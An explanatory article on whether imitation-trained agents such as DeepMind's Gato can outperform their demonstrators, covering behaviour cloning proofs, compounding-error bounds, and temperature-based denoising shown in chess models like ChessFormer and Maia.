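# Whether agents trained by imitation can exceed their demonstrators

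## Generalist agents trained by imitation and the dispute over their limits

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour. Engineers collect records of a person or a program doing a task, then adjust a model until it predicts what that person or program did at each moment. The result is an agent, a system that takes in observations and puts out actions. The method suits skills that are hard to write down as rules. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly a robot should grasp a wet cup.

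The limit claim is that an agent trained only by imitation cannot perform better than its demonstrations. It drew wide attention in 2022, when the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a generalist agent, meaning one model that handles hundreds of unrelated tasks. Gato learned almost everything it could do by imitation.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

A hypothetical wheeled robot has to drive to a charging dock. It loses one point for every move and earns ten for reaching the dock. The whole trip takes four moves if the robot turns left at a fork in the route and seven if it turns right. A human operator drives the robot ten times and turns left on eight of the runs.

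Each run is a trajectory, a recorded sequence of observations, actions and, if logged, rewards. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, which is 6 for a left-hand run and 3 for a right-hand run. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the return-to-go as the sum of rewards from a given step to the end. After the first move of a left-hand run it is 7, because three more moves and the ten points are still to come.

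The operator is the demonstrator, the person or program whose recorded behaviour a model learns to predict. The model learns a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. In modern agents this rule is a neural network. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the policy to give a higher probability to whatever the demonstrator did. If the fit is perfect, the robot's policy turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time.

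Behaviour cloning does not use the score in training. If the operator turned right, the agent is trained to turn right, even though the turn loses three points. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Behaviour cloning has no such pull towards better results, so the limit claim seems like common sense. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) addresses this "common point of confusion" by saying that designers do not generally intend the agent to outperform the expert. But an agent may do better or worse than its designers intended, and it is common for agents to do worse. In robotics, for example, a slightly misaligned grasp can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covers, which leaves the policy with nothing to copy.

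### Gato's training

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with about 1.2 billion parameters. Gato uses the same weights to play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence, so the researchers converted all the data into sequences of tokens. They split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses on a game controller were already whole numbers. Joint torques vary continuously between −1 and 1, so the researchers divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 upwards to avoid overlapping with the numbers for text. For each successive moment in a task, they wrote the observation tokens, then a separator, then the action tokens.

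Training minimized this loss, here for a single sequence of tokens *s*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l} m(l)\,\log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

The model reads the tokens up to position *l* − 1 and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is about 0.22 if the true token was given a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it was given 0.1. The mask *m* is 1 for text and for an agent's logged actions, and 0 for everything else. Gato was therefore trained to predict what the demonstrator did, but not what the game screen or the robot's camera would show next. The sequence does not include rewards.

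Most of the demonstrators were programs. For each simulated environment, the researchers recorded part of the experience of strong reinforcement-learning agents, often while the agents were still training. These agents usually specialized in that one environment. For BabyAI, a grid world resembling a children's puzzle, the researchers used a scripted bot with access to hidden information. People supplied the text and captioned images, which made up about 15% of each training batch.

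An agent that is still learning often plays badly, so the researchers filtered its episodes, or single runs of a task. They kept an episode only if its return was at least 80% of the expert return for that task. They defined the expert return as the recorded agent's best average return over a window of consecutive episodes, which kept a single lucky run from setting the standard. The window was a tenth of all the episodes or 1,000, whichever was smaller. The filter probably removed most of the Atari episodes, since the researchers recorded about 20,000 per game and the training set holds 63,400 for 51 games, or about 1,240 each.

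Many tasks share the same body, kind of observations and controls, so the researchers used a demonstration to show Gato which task it faced. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. At run time, Gato received the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, followed by the first real observation. It then produced an action token by token, the environment responded, and the process repeated. The prompt mainly identifies the task. It is too short to teach a new one, because a single image can use more than a hundred tokens, and the researchers found no significant gain from it in early trials on new environments.

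### Headline results

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the scores, on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the task's expert gets 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It averaged 93% in BabyAI and 91% in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation levels, but 31% on the main set of Atari games.

Gato nevertheless matched or beat the average human, a much lower standard than the expert, on 23 Atari games, and on 11 of them it scored more than twice as high. The Atari data came from reinforcement-learning agents, not humans. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that these agents still outperformed Gato, so its superhuman scores are not evidence that an imitator can exceed its demonstrators.

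The Atari shortfall doesn't support the limit claim either. The filter kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert return, so in a game where random play earns almost nothing, a score of 31% is far below the worst demonstration in the training set. Gato had therefore not reached any ceiling that imitation may impose on these games. Reed and colleagues suggest that more capacity might close the gap, and a network of the same size that they trained only on Atari did much better.

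### The dispute of 2022

Belrose, Lorenz and Menaster (2022), in a summary for non-specialists that shares the title of the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, expected larger versions of Gato to perform much better. But they argued that "scaling alone would not allow Gato to exceed expert performance on diverse tasks", because it is trained to copy the experts and has no opportunity to explore new behaviour.

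Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, replied under the post that this was a common mistake and that "Imitation can exceed experts or demonstrations", and listed several ways it can do so.

- Experts, humans above all, sometimes slip at random, and an agent that has learned what they normally do can do it every time.
- Experts have different strengths, so an agent that learned the opening from one chess player and the endgame from another could beat both.
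- The same goes for episodes, since training can keep the good ones, drop the bad ones and distil what remains into a better policy.
- A model can also improve by training on its own outputs, or by pooling the predictions of several versions of itself.
- If the model predicts what the environment will do, it can try out courses of action in simulation, pick the best and then train on the results.
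- If the training data include rewards, a user can ask for a high one, and the model will estimate what behaviour would have earned it.
- Larger models should do all this better, because they generalize further from the same data.

Two items on the list do not fit Gato as DeepMind built it. Asking for a high reward works with a Decision Transformer, a related kind of model that trains on returns-to-go alongside observations and actions. Branwen was unsure whether Gato counted as one, but it does not, because its token sequence does not include rewards. Planning by simulation does not fit either, because the loss mask excluded images and sensor readings, so Gato never learned to predict them. Branwen's point was not limited to Gato, however, and he noted that later agents could easily include the rewards.

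The two sides also disagreed about a chart showing how many tasks Gato completed at or above each percentage of the expert score. Belrose and colleagues reported that Gato matched specialist performance on nearly 200 tasks, and they concluded that it "did not significantly outperform the agents it learned from". Branwen took the same result, a third of the tasks at 100% or more, as a sign that there was no ceiling, but regretted that the paper had no table showing how far above 100% the scores went. Without that table, the chart does not settle the dispute, because an agent that exactly equals its demonstrator will score a little above 100% on about half of its tasks by chance.

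A milder version of the limit claim appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic, in the thread *a generalist agent new deepmind publication*. One commenter argued that Gato "just" does mimicry, and that mimicry "can't much exceed the demonstrations". Others asked why a model trained to predict sequences could not learn to simulate the outcomes of its actions. The commenter conceded that it could, though very inefficiently, and made a narrower claim that a scaled-up Gato would need scaled-up demonstrations, and most of the intelligence it gained would already be in those demonstrations. This claim is easier to defend than a strict ceiling. If it is right, an imitator could somewhat exceed its demonstrators, but progress would still depend on the quality of the data.

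### Three marks to exceed

Part of the dispute comes from the word "exceed". Belrose and colleagues wrote about expert performance, while Branwen wrote about "experts or demonstrations". These differ because one expert can produce both good and bad demonstrations. An imitator can perform above or below three reference points, and a public dataset gives figures for each. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

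| Mark | Meaning | Score in the Hopper data |
|---|---|---|
| Data average | mean return of all the trajectories | 17 |
| Best demonstrator | highest average return of any one demonstrator | about 44 |
| Best trajectory | highest return of any single trajectory | 99 |

The scores come from the dataset statistics in *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023). The data average and the best trajectory are from the "medium-replay" dataset. According to *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022), this dataset holds the experience that one reinforcement-learning agent collected while it trained to a middling level. Its demonstrators are in effect the successive versions of that agent, from beginner to fair hopper. The figure of 44 is the average score of the final version, which researchers recorded separately in the "medium" dataset. It is used as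 the best demonstrator's score on the assumption that no earlier version was better.

Suppose an imitator trains on the medium-replay data and averages 30. It would be true to say that it outperformed its training data, since it beats the data average by 13 points. But it is 14 points worse than the best agent it learned from and 69 points short of the best single run. An imitator that averaged 60 would also beat the best demonstrator, but would still be far from the best run. In raw returns, the best run scores six to seven times the average. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) reports a mean of 467 and a maximum of 3,193 for a slightly larger count of the same data.

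The best trajectory is a demanding mark, because even the demonstrator falls short of it on average. The middling Hopper agent averaged 44, but its runs ranged from 10 to 100 under the same policy. Its best run owed much to luck in the starting position and in the actions it sampled, so an imitator that falls short of that run may still be better than the agent that produced it. The choice of mark matters less for some datasets. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a middling agent averaged 41 and its best run scored 45. An agent that passes the highest of the three marks is still not necessarily an expert, because the best return in a logged dataset is often far below expert level, as Nguyen and colleagues observe.

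In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends its data only if its average reward is higher than that of every expert who contributed, so beating the mixture of them is not enough. Reed and colleagues used much the same standard for Gato. They defined expert return as the best average return that a demonstrator sustained, so a score of 100% means equalling the best demonstrator. Belrose and colleagues also state the limit claim relative to the best demonstrator.

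Some people infer that an agent that cannot exceed its demonstrators is also less dangerous. This inference depends on additional premises, so it could be wrong even if agents trained by imitation cannot exceed their demonstrators.

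## Why a perfect imitator does no better than its data

Under ideal conditions, a short proof shows that a perfect imitator does no better than its demonstrators do on average. The policy that best predicts a group of demonstrators is a mixture of them, and a mixture's expected reward is the average of its members' expected rewards.

### The best prediction is a mixture of the demonstrators

Behaviour cloning minimizes cross-entropy, which is Gato's loss averaged over the recorded actions. At the fork on the way to the charging dock, where the operator turned left on 80% of the runs, a model that gives left a probability of *q* has an average loss of

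$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.500 at *q* = 0.8, 0.526 at 0.7 and 0.545 at 0.9. The minimum is at 0.8, the frequency with which the operator turned left, although a robot that turned left more often would earn more points.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues treat the case of *k* demonstrators with policies *f*₁ to *f*ₖ. They assume that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the recorded action *y* in any situation *x*. The frequencies in the data are then the average of the policies:

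$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for each action equals how often the demonstrators take that action, in every situation. So the perfect imitator behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random for each decision and copied what that demonstrator would do.

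### The mixture earns the average

A policy's expected reward is the average reward of its actions, weighted by how probable each action is. Averaging several policies therefore averages their rewards. If *R* stands for expected reward and *f̂* for the perfect imitator, then

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues. The inequality holds because an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it.

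Suppose two people answer exam questions worth one point each. One is always right and averages 1.0, and the other is right half the time and averages 0.5. If each supplies half of the data, 75% of the recorded answers are right, so a perfect imitator averages 0.75, which is between the two demonstrators' scores. If the stronger one supplied 90% of the data, the imitator would average 0.95. Increasing that share further can bring the average arbitrarily close to 1.0, but no mix of the two can raise it above 1.0.

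The proof shows that a perfect imitator performs exactly as well as the average of its data. This is a stronger result than showing that it cannot beat the best demonstrator, whose performance is usually above that average. The two are equal only if all the demonstrators are equally good or there is only one.

The data average is also a more reliable limit than the best demonstrator's score. Zhang and colleagues point out that an imitator might exceed its demonstrators if some of them were more likely than others to have supplied a given answer. Suppose two people each know a different half of a syllabus and answer only the questions they know. Every recorded answer is right, so the imitator scores 1.0 on the whole exam, while either person would have to guess on half of it. The imitator exceeds the best demonstrator but only equals the data average, which is also 1.0.

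### Sequences of decisions

In a longer task, each action affects which situations come next. An imitator that copies one demonstrator at the first step and another at the second might reach some situations more often than the demonstrators did, and it is not obvious that its average return would match theirs.

The reason is easiest to see for a model that reads the whole history, as Gato does up to the length of its context. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The environment determines some of these probabilities, and they are the same whoever is acting. The rest are the probabilities of actions. If the model matches those, it produces every complete run as often as it occurs in the data, so its average return equals the average in the data.

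A policy that sees only the current state cannot tell which demonstrator it has been following. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves a result that covers this case. It uses the occupancy measure, the expected number of times a policy visits a state and takes a given action there, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times occupancy.

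Suppose the left-hand route to the dock has a second fork, where going straight on gives a return of 6 and a wrong turn gives 2. The right-hand route still gives 3. Two operators drive 100 runs each.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the first fork | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| Straight on at the second fork | 100 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 125 of 150 |
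| Average return | 6 | 3.5 | 4.75 |

The perfect imitator turns left 75% of the time and, if it reaches the second fork, goes straight on five times out of six. Its average return is

$$0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2\right) = 4.75$$

which is the data average. Operator A reaches the second fork twice as often as operator B and so has twice the weight there. If the two had equal weight at that fork, the policy would earn only 4.5. Behaviour cloning gets the weights right without any special step, because every visit to a state adds one training example.

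The proof by Syed and colleagues uses the conservation rule that visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other states. The rule is linear, so if two sets of visit counts satisfy it, their average does too. Any set of counts that satisfies the rule is the occupancy measure of a policy, and dividing the count for each action by the total for its state gives that policy. So the pooled policy has the pooled counts and earns the pooled average. Syed and colleagues proved this for a finite number of states and actions, and used it to replace a random choice among several policies with a single policy of equal value.

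*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and act identically in them. But matching the occupancy measure does not determine what a policy does in states the demonstrators never reached. This doesn't affect a perfect imitator, which never reaches those states either, but real imitators do reach them.

### Why real clones fall below the data average

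Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ordinary guarantees for prediction do not carry over to imitation, because a learned policy influences the inputs it sees next. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the clone can lose at most one point per step. Let *ε* be the probability that the clone errs in a state that the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, one mistake takes the clone into unfamiliar states, where it loses a point on every remaining step. The clone has *T* chances to make that mistake, each with probability *ε*, and each mistake loses it at most *T* points, so its expected loss from mistakes is at most *T*²*ε*. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the bound would be *Tε*.

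In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound in full and note that it is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*. They cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to predict from its own outputs. With an error rate of 1%, his formula gives about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and about 29 over 100 steps, where there would be only one if errors did not compound.

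The worst case is often far from what happens. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) cloned a driving simulator's autopilot. The clone makes 1,200 decisions a minute. If it erred once in 10,000 decisions, it would average 0.12 mistakes a minute, but the quadratic bound would allow 144 bad steps in that minute. Kieto reports that the clone drove for hours without a collision, on routes both in and outside the training data, though there was no other traffic and this was Kieto's observation, not a controlled measurement. The data may have helped too, since each recording began with the car slightly off centre, by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, which gave the clone some examples of returning to the lane. An early version trained on about seven minutes of manual driving crashed on about one run in ten.

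Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The clone drives, the demonstrator labels the right action in each state the clone reaches, and the clone trains again on all the data collected. A policy that errs at rate *ε* in the states it visits then has an extra cost of at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. DAgger still trains the clone to imitate, so it brings the clone closer to the demonstrator's performance but doesn't train it to do better.

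A clone can also fall short because it has less information than the demonstrator did. Suppose the left-hand route is blocked on 20% of runs, and the operator hears about it by radio and turns right on exactly those runs. A clone without the radio learns to turn left 80% of the time, whether or not the route is open. It drives into the blockage on 16% of runs and takes the long way round unnecessarily on another 16%. More data would not help, because the clone already matches the operator's frequencies exactly. Gato's BabyAI demonstrator and Kieto's autopilot also had information that their imitators lacked.

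### A better bound for long tasks

For years the quadratic bound supported the view that behaviour cloning is a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic if the clone trains with the logarithmic loss that language models and Gato use. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that

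$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the clone's shortfall, the demonstrator's average return minus the clone's. On the right, *R* is the largest possible return, *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails. The older bound had an extra factor of *T*. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a *δ* of 1%, the clone loses at most about 1.5% of the maximum return, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, *R* grows with *T*, so the bound grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

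Foster and colleagues got this result by counting runs with a mistake instead of counting mistakes. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one slip in every run. It could also mean that one run in a hundred is wrong from start to finish, which does far less damage. The per-step error rate is the same in both cases, so the old bound has to allow for the worse one. The logarithmic loss can tell them apart. A model that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps gives the whole run a probability of only 0.37, which raises its loss. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the demonstrator pass through the same states. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is choosing the actions, and errors in unfamiliar states no longer need separate treatment. The shortfall is at most *R* times that probability.

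The same argument limits how far a clone can outperform its demonstrator. If the two disagree on 1% of runs, the clone's average return can be higher by at most 1% of *R*. A clone can outperform a consistent demonstrator only by acting differently, so the more closely it imitates, the less it can gain.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as demonstrators and gave each clone the same architecture as its demonstrator. On a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the clones' shortfall did not grow with task length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, and the researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex network.

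The new bound depends on several conditions, and compounding can return without them.

- The model has to be able to represent the demonstrator. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, if it cannot, next-token prediction gets worse as sequences lengthen.
- The policy has to reuse its parameters across steps, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth comes back.
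- The demonstrator has to be consistent. If its actions are partly random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of *n*, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed still grows with the square of *T*. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) also gives a case with a noisy demonstrator in which some dependence on length is unavoidable.
- The actions have to be discrete. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain that with continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

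The last condition matters most for robots. A clone almost never reproduces a real-valued torque exactly, so its actions differ slightly from the demonstrator's at almost every step, and the dynamics of the task can magnify these differences. One common fix is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without reacting to each new state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors over *T* steps can grow as 2^*T* for a policy that sees only the current state, and that chunks of *k* actions reduce this to (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*). For 20 steps and chunks of five, the growth factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. Another fix is to add noise while the demonstrator acts, so that the data include recoveries from small errors.

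These results all concern imperfect clones. *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes that the quadratic term scales with the fitting error, so a learner that imitates perfectly has no compounding error. Reducing compounding error therefore brings a clone's performance up towards the data average but does not raise that average.

### The assumptions behind the limit

The proof that a perfect imitator matches the average performance in its data depends on five assumptions. Each way of exceeding the demonstrations drops at least one of these assumptions.

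- The imitator samples plainly, drawing each action with the probability that it learned. Averaging out the demonstrators' errors drops this assumption. At a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable action almost every time, the robot with one fork turns left on nearly every run and earns close to 6 points instead of 5.4.
- Nobody selects for quality. Return conditioning drops this assumption, because a user asks the model for the behaviour that went with high returns. Gato's filter already bent it, since the researchers used the returns to decide which episodes to keep.
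- Rewards play no part in training. Joining the best parts of different trajectories usually means dropping this assumption, because the learner needs the logged rewards to tell which parts are best. In the example with two forks, the imitator mixed the two operators' behaviour at random and gained nothing. Reinforcement fine-tuning drops the assumption too, using rewards that the agent earns by its own behaviour.
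- The data are infinite and cover every situation that the imitator will meet. No real dataset does, so a real model has to generalize, and its behaviour in new situations may be worse or better than a demonstrator's would have been. The argument that larger models exceed their data starts here, along with the related claim that predicting people can take more ability than imitating them.
- The imitator has the same information as the demonstrator. The clone without the radio had less and did worse. Broader data can tip the balance the other way, because a model that learns from thousands of people may know things that no single one of them knew.

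## Averaging out the demonstrators' errors

The proof that a perfect imitator earns only the data average assumes plain sampling. A user can change the sampling after training by setting a temperature *T*. The model then gives action *a* the probability

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the model squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. The robot that learned to turn left 80% of the time now does so 94% of the time and averages 5.8 points, more than the operator's 5.4. The robot improves because the operator usually chose the better route. If the operator had turned right on 80% of the runs, a temperature near zero would have made the robot take the worse route almost every time.

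### One demonstrator who slips at random

Suppose a chess player has five legal moves, one of which is best. The player picks one of the five at random 40% of the time and plays the best move the rest of the time. A random pick is the best move one time in five, so the player finds it 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of the time and plays each of the four bad moves 8% of the time. A clone that reproduces these probabilities exactly also plays the best move 68% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 95% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

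The difference grows over a game. The player gets through ten such positions without a mistake about 2% of the time, and through forty about once in five million games. A low-temperature clone gets through them without a mistake every time, so it could beat both the player's average and the best game in any realistic set of records.

The player doesn't have to be good. One who picked at random 90% of the time would still play the best move most often, 28% of the time compared with 18% for each bad move, but the clone would need more recorded games to learn which move was ahead. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator acts perfectly except for choosing uniformly at random with some probability below 1, there is always a temperature below which the clone outperforms them. Uniformly random errors are a strong assumption, because they mean the demonstrator never favours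 a particular wrong move.

### Individual and shared errors

A clone of several demonstrators learns to give each move the average of the probabilities the demonstrators give it. Near zero temperature, the clone plays the move with the highest average. This works like a vote in which each demonstrator can split one vote among several moves. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, though a move can win with less than half of the total.

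In the following position, three players each have a favourite blunder.

| | Best move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Clone at temperature 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Clone near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The clone never errs, even though each player errs more than half the time. Now suppose that blunder A captures a pawn the opponent left as bait, and all three players make that capture 60% of the time. The average is then 40% for the best move and 60% for the blunder, so the low-temperature clone blunders every time. It plays worse than all three demonstrators, and worse than it would with plain sampling.

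The outcome therefore depends less on how often the demonstrators err than on whether they make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if a policy that always takes the most probable action also beats that demonstrator. The comparison is an average over all situations, so a clone can repeat a shared error in some situations and still beat the best demonstrator if it gains more in others.

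They also prove a result for specialists. In an example with five players, five types of position and five legal moves in each position, each player is perfect in one type and moves at random in the other four, so each finds the best move in 36% of positions overall. Averaged over the five players, the best move in any position has a probability of 36% and each bad move has 16%, so the low-temperature clone always picks the best move. The only condition on the test is that it includes at least two types of position, since the clone can't beat a specialist tested only on its own type.

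This result also depends on the errors being random. If the four non-specialists all preferred the same wrong move in each type of position, that move would get 80% of the vote. The clone would always be wrong, while each player would still be right in 20% of positions.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested both cases with simulated experts who wrote short texts about fictional people and places. In the first experiment, each expert got a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable word. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. If 20 of the 100 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 are scattered over many wrong ones, the correct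 answer is still the most common.

Real non-experts often share misconceptions, but the researchers argue that a model can still exceed its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In their second experiment, each expert knew certain areas well and was more likely to write about them. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. Because the best-informed people write most of the text on each question, correct answers can outnumber a misconception in that text even when more people hold the misconception.

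### ChessFormer

Researchers can test this with real people in chess, because the website Lichess rates every player and publishes the games. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from 2023. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The networks received the moves and the result as text, one character at a time, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

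To measure the networks' strength, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They had first found that these levels corresponded to Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard Elo formula, the first network has an expected score of about 95% against a player rated 1000, and the second has about 76% against a player rated 1300. Both networks clearly exceeded their best demonstrators, but only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

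To find the source of the gain, the researchers then analyzed 100 games that the 1000-rated network played against the weakest Stockfish. For each move, they used Stockfish to compare the low-temperature choice with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Average probability of winning | Share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
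| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain in the probability of winning was only 2.15 percentage points, and much of it came from a few positions. In some positions the gain exceeded 5 points. This pattern fits the voting account, because an amateur can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If other players would have avoided that blunder, the vote removes it. But even at the lowest temperature, about 70% of the network's moves differed from the engine's first choice, so much of the demonstrators' weakness remained.

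Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so it is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500.

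This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique. It also shows how spread out the moves are, not whether the best move is the most common. The ratings could instead reflect the networks' limits. All three were the same size and played without seeing the board, so about 1500 may be the highest rating such a network can reach. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

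If only one person has ever faced a position, there are no other players' moves from that position to average. The network has to combine what players did in similar positions, so even this simple way of exceeding the demonstrators relies on generalization. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in the network's internal representations, which separated openings from positions where the game was already decided.

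They also found that low temperatures improved ordinary language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. The experiment did not score the people whose writing the models had learned from, so it supports the claim that low temperature removes errors but cannot show that the models exceeded those people.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say that it is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Each move the clone chooses is one that its demonstrators, or players like them, already tend to make. The clone makes such moves more consistently, so it can play a game that none of them would have played.

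### Maia and the blunders that players share

An earlier set of chess networks shows both the gain from voting and its limit. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, nine networks that learned to predict human moves. Each trained on 12 million Lichess games from one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to play, without looking ahead, so it works like a clone at zero temperature. The aim was to resemble human players, not to beat them, and Maia matched 46% to 52% of the moves in test games.

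Each network nevertheless plays better than the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the 1100 network to "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They do not say how large the gain is, so ChessFormer remains the better measurement. They also note that Maia still makes many human-like blunders.

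The reason is that many blunders are shared, so the vote does not remove them. CSSLab (2020), the Maia team's laboratory at the University of Toronto, reports that when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. This would not be possible if weak players made good moves interrupted by random errors, a possibility the team had considered. Since Maia plays whatever it predicts, it would make the same mistake in those positions.

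Some positions also mislead many players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that had occurred repeatedly and trained a network to predict whether more than 10% of the players had blundered there, meaning that their move lowered their winning probability by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict players stop making at a rating of about 1500, so a clone of weaker players would learn to make it.

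Individuals have consistent habits as well. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that further training on one person's games raised Maia's accuracy to as much as 65% for some players. Using networks fitted to 400 players, the researchers could identify the player from a set of 100 games 98% of the time. A low-temperature clone of one person would drop that person's occasional slips but keep their habitual mistakes. The proof for a single noisy demonstrator assumes that every error is random, so it overstates what cloning one real person can achieve.

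### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, researchers use a model as its own demonstrator by sampling its answers and training it to imitate them. If they sampled from its unmodified probabilities and it learned perfectly, the model would not change, because those probabilities already minimize the loss. To improve the model, they have to alter the sampling or add information.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a language model on its own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, one per problem, with the ordinary imitation loss. They altered only the sampling. They changed the temperature and in most runs also used truncation, which removes improbable tokens before the model picks one. They did not check whether the solutions worked, and used no reward or stronger model.

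After imitation training, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of problems at the first attempt, up from 42.4%, on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming. The other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points. Each model's demonstrator was its original version, so all six imitators exceeded their demonstrators.

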